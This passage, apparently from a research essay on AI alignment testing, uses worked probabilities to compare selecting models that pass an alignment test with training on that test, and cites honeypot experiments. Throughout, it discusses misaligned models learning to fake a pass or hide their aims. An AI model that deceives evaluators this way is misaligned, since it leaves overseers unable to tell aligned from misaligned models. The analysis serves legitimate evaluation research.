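Suppose the developer adds the test to the training, and a misaligned model can learn to pass through a small change that leaves its aims intact. If all 1,000 models learn to pass, passing no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is still 10 per cent. Selection avoids this problem because it rejects finished models without training them to pass.

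Selecting models that pass a test, however, helps little when few models are aligned and the test is weak. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as others to pass, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 per cent. In that case, the developer needs better training methods.

The argument for training on the test starts from the same formula. Training may make the test less informative but produce more aligned models. Suppose that after such training every model passes and 60 per cent are aligned. The test is now useless, but a model is more likely to be aligned than under selection, which gave 50 per cent. If training raises the share of aligned models only to 30 per cent, selection is better. A misaligned model could learn to fake a pass, but the same training might push other models towards real alignment, so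 we can't predict the outcome from the risk of faking alone.

The effect of a test may also depend on when it is used. Early in training, a model may be unable to fake a pass, so rewarding good behaviour could shape its aims before they become fixed. Later, a more capable model might learn only to hide its aims, so the same test could be harmful.

Cost also favours training on the test. In the original example only 18 per cent of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only one large training run, and will release the model regardless of the test result, gets an aligned model 10 per cent of the time without training on the test. For that company, training on the test would be worthwhile even if it raised the share only to 30 per cent.

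The 50 per cent figure also assumes that each attempt is independent. In practice, the same people tend to try similar methods, which may all work fairly well or all fail. Suppose the developer's methods are equally likely to produce aligned models 20 per cent of the time or never. The average is still 10 per cent. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a model that passes in either case. The chance that this model is aligned is 69 per cent if the methods can work and zero if they can't, or about 35 per cent overall.

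Each failure is therefore evidence about the methods as well as the model. After five failures in a row, the chance that the methods can work at all has fallen from 50 to about 27 per cent. It may then be wiser to change the methods than to train a sixth model the same way.

Anthropic's near-copies of the honeypot test are a real example of training on a test. The honeypot score improved enormously but the audit score did not, as one would expect if the test had become much less informative and the model hardly more aligned. The model trained on the advice data did better on the audit, so that data probably improved its behaviour more generally.

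But Kutasov and colleagues also used honeypot scores to decide which version of the data to try next, which falls between pure selection and direct training. No model was rewarded for its score, but the researchers could still change the data in ways that raised it. This could inflate the scores beyond the luck of picking the best of many versions. The more closely the researchers followed the scores, the more their search would have resembled training on the test.
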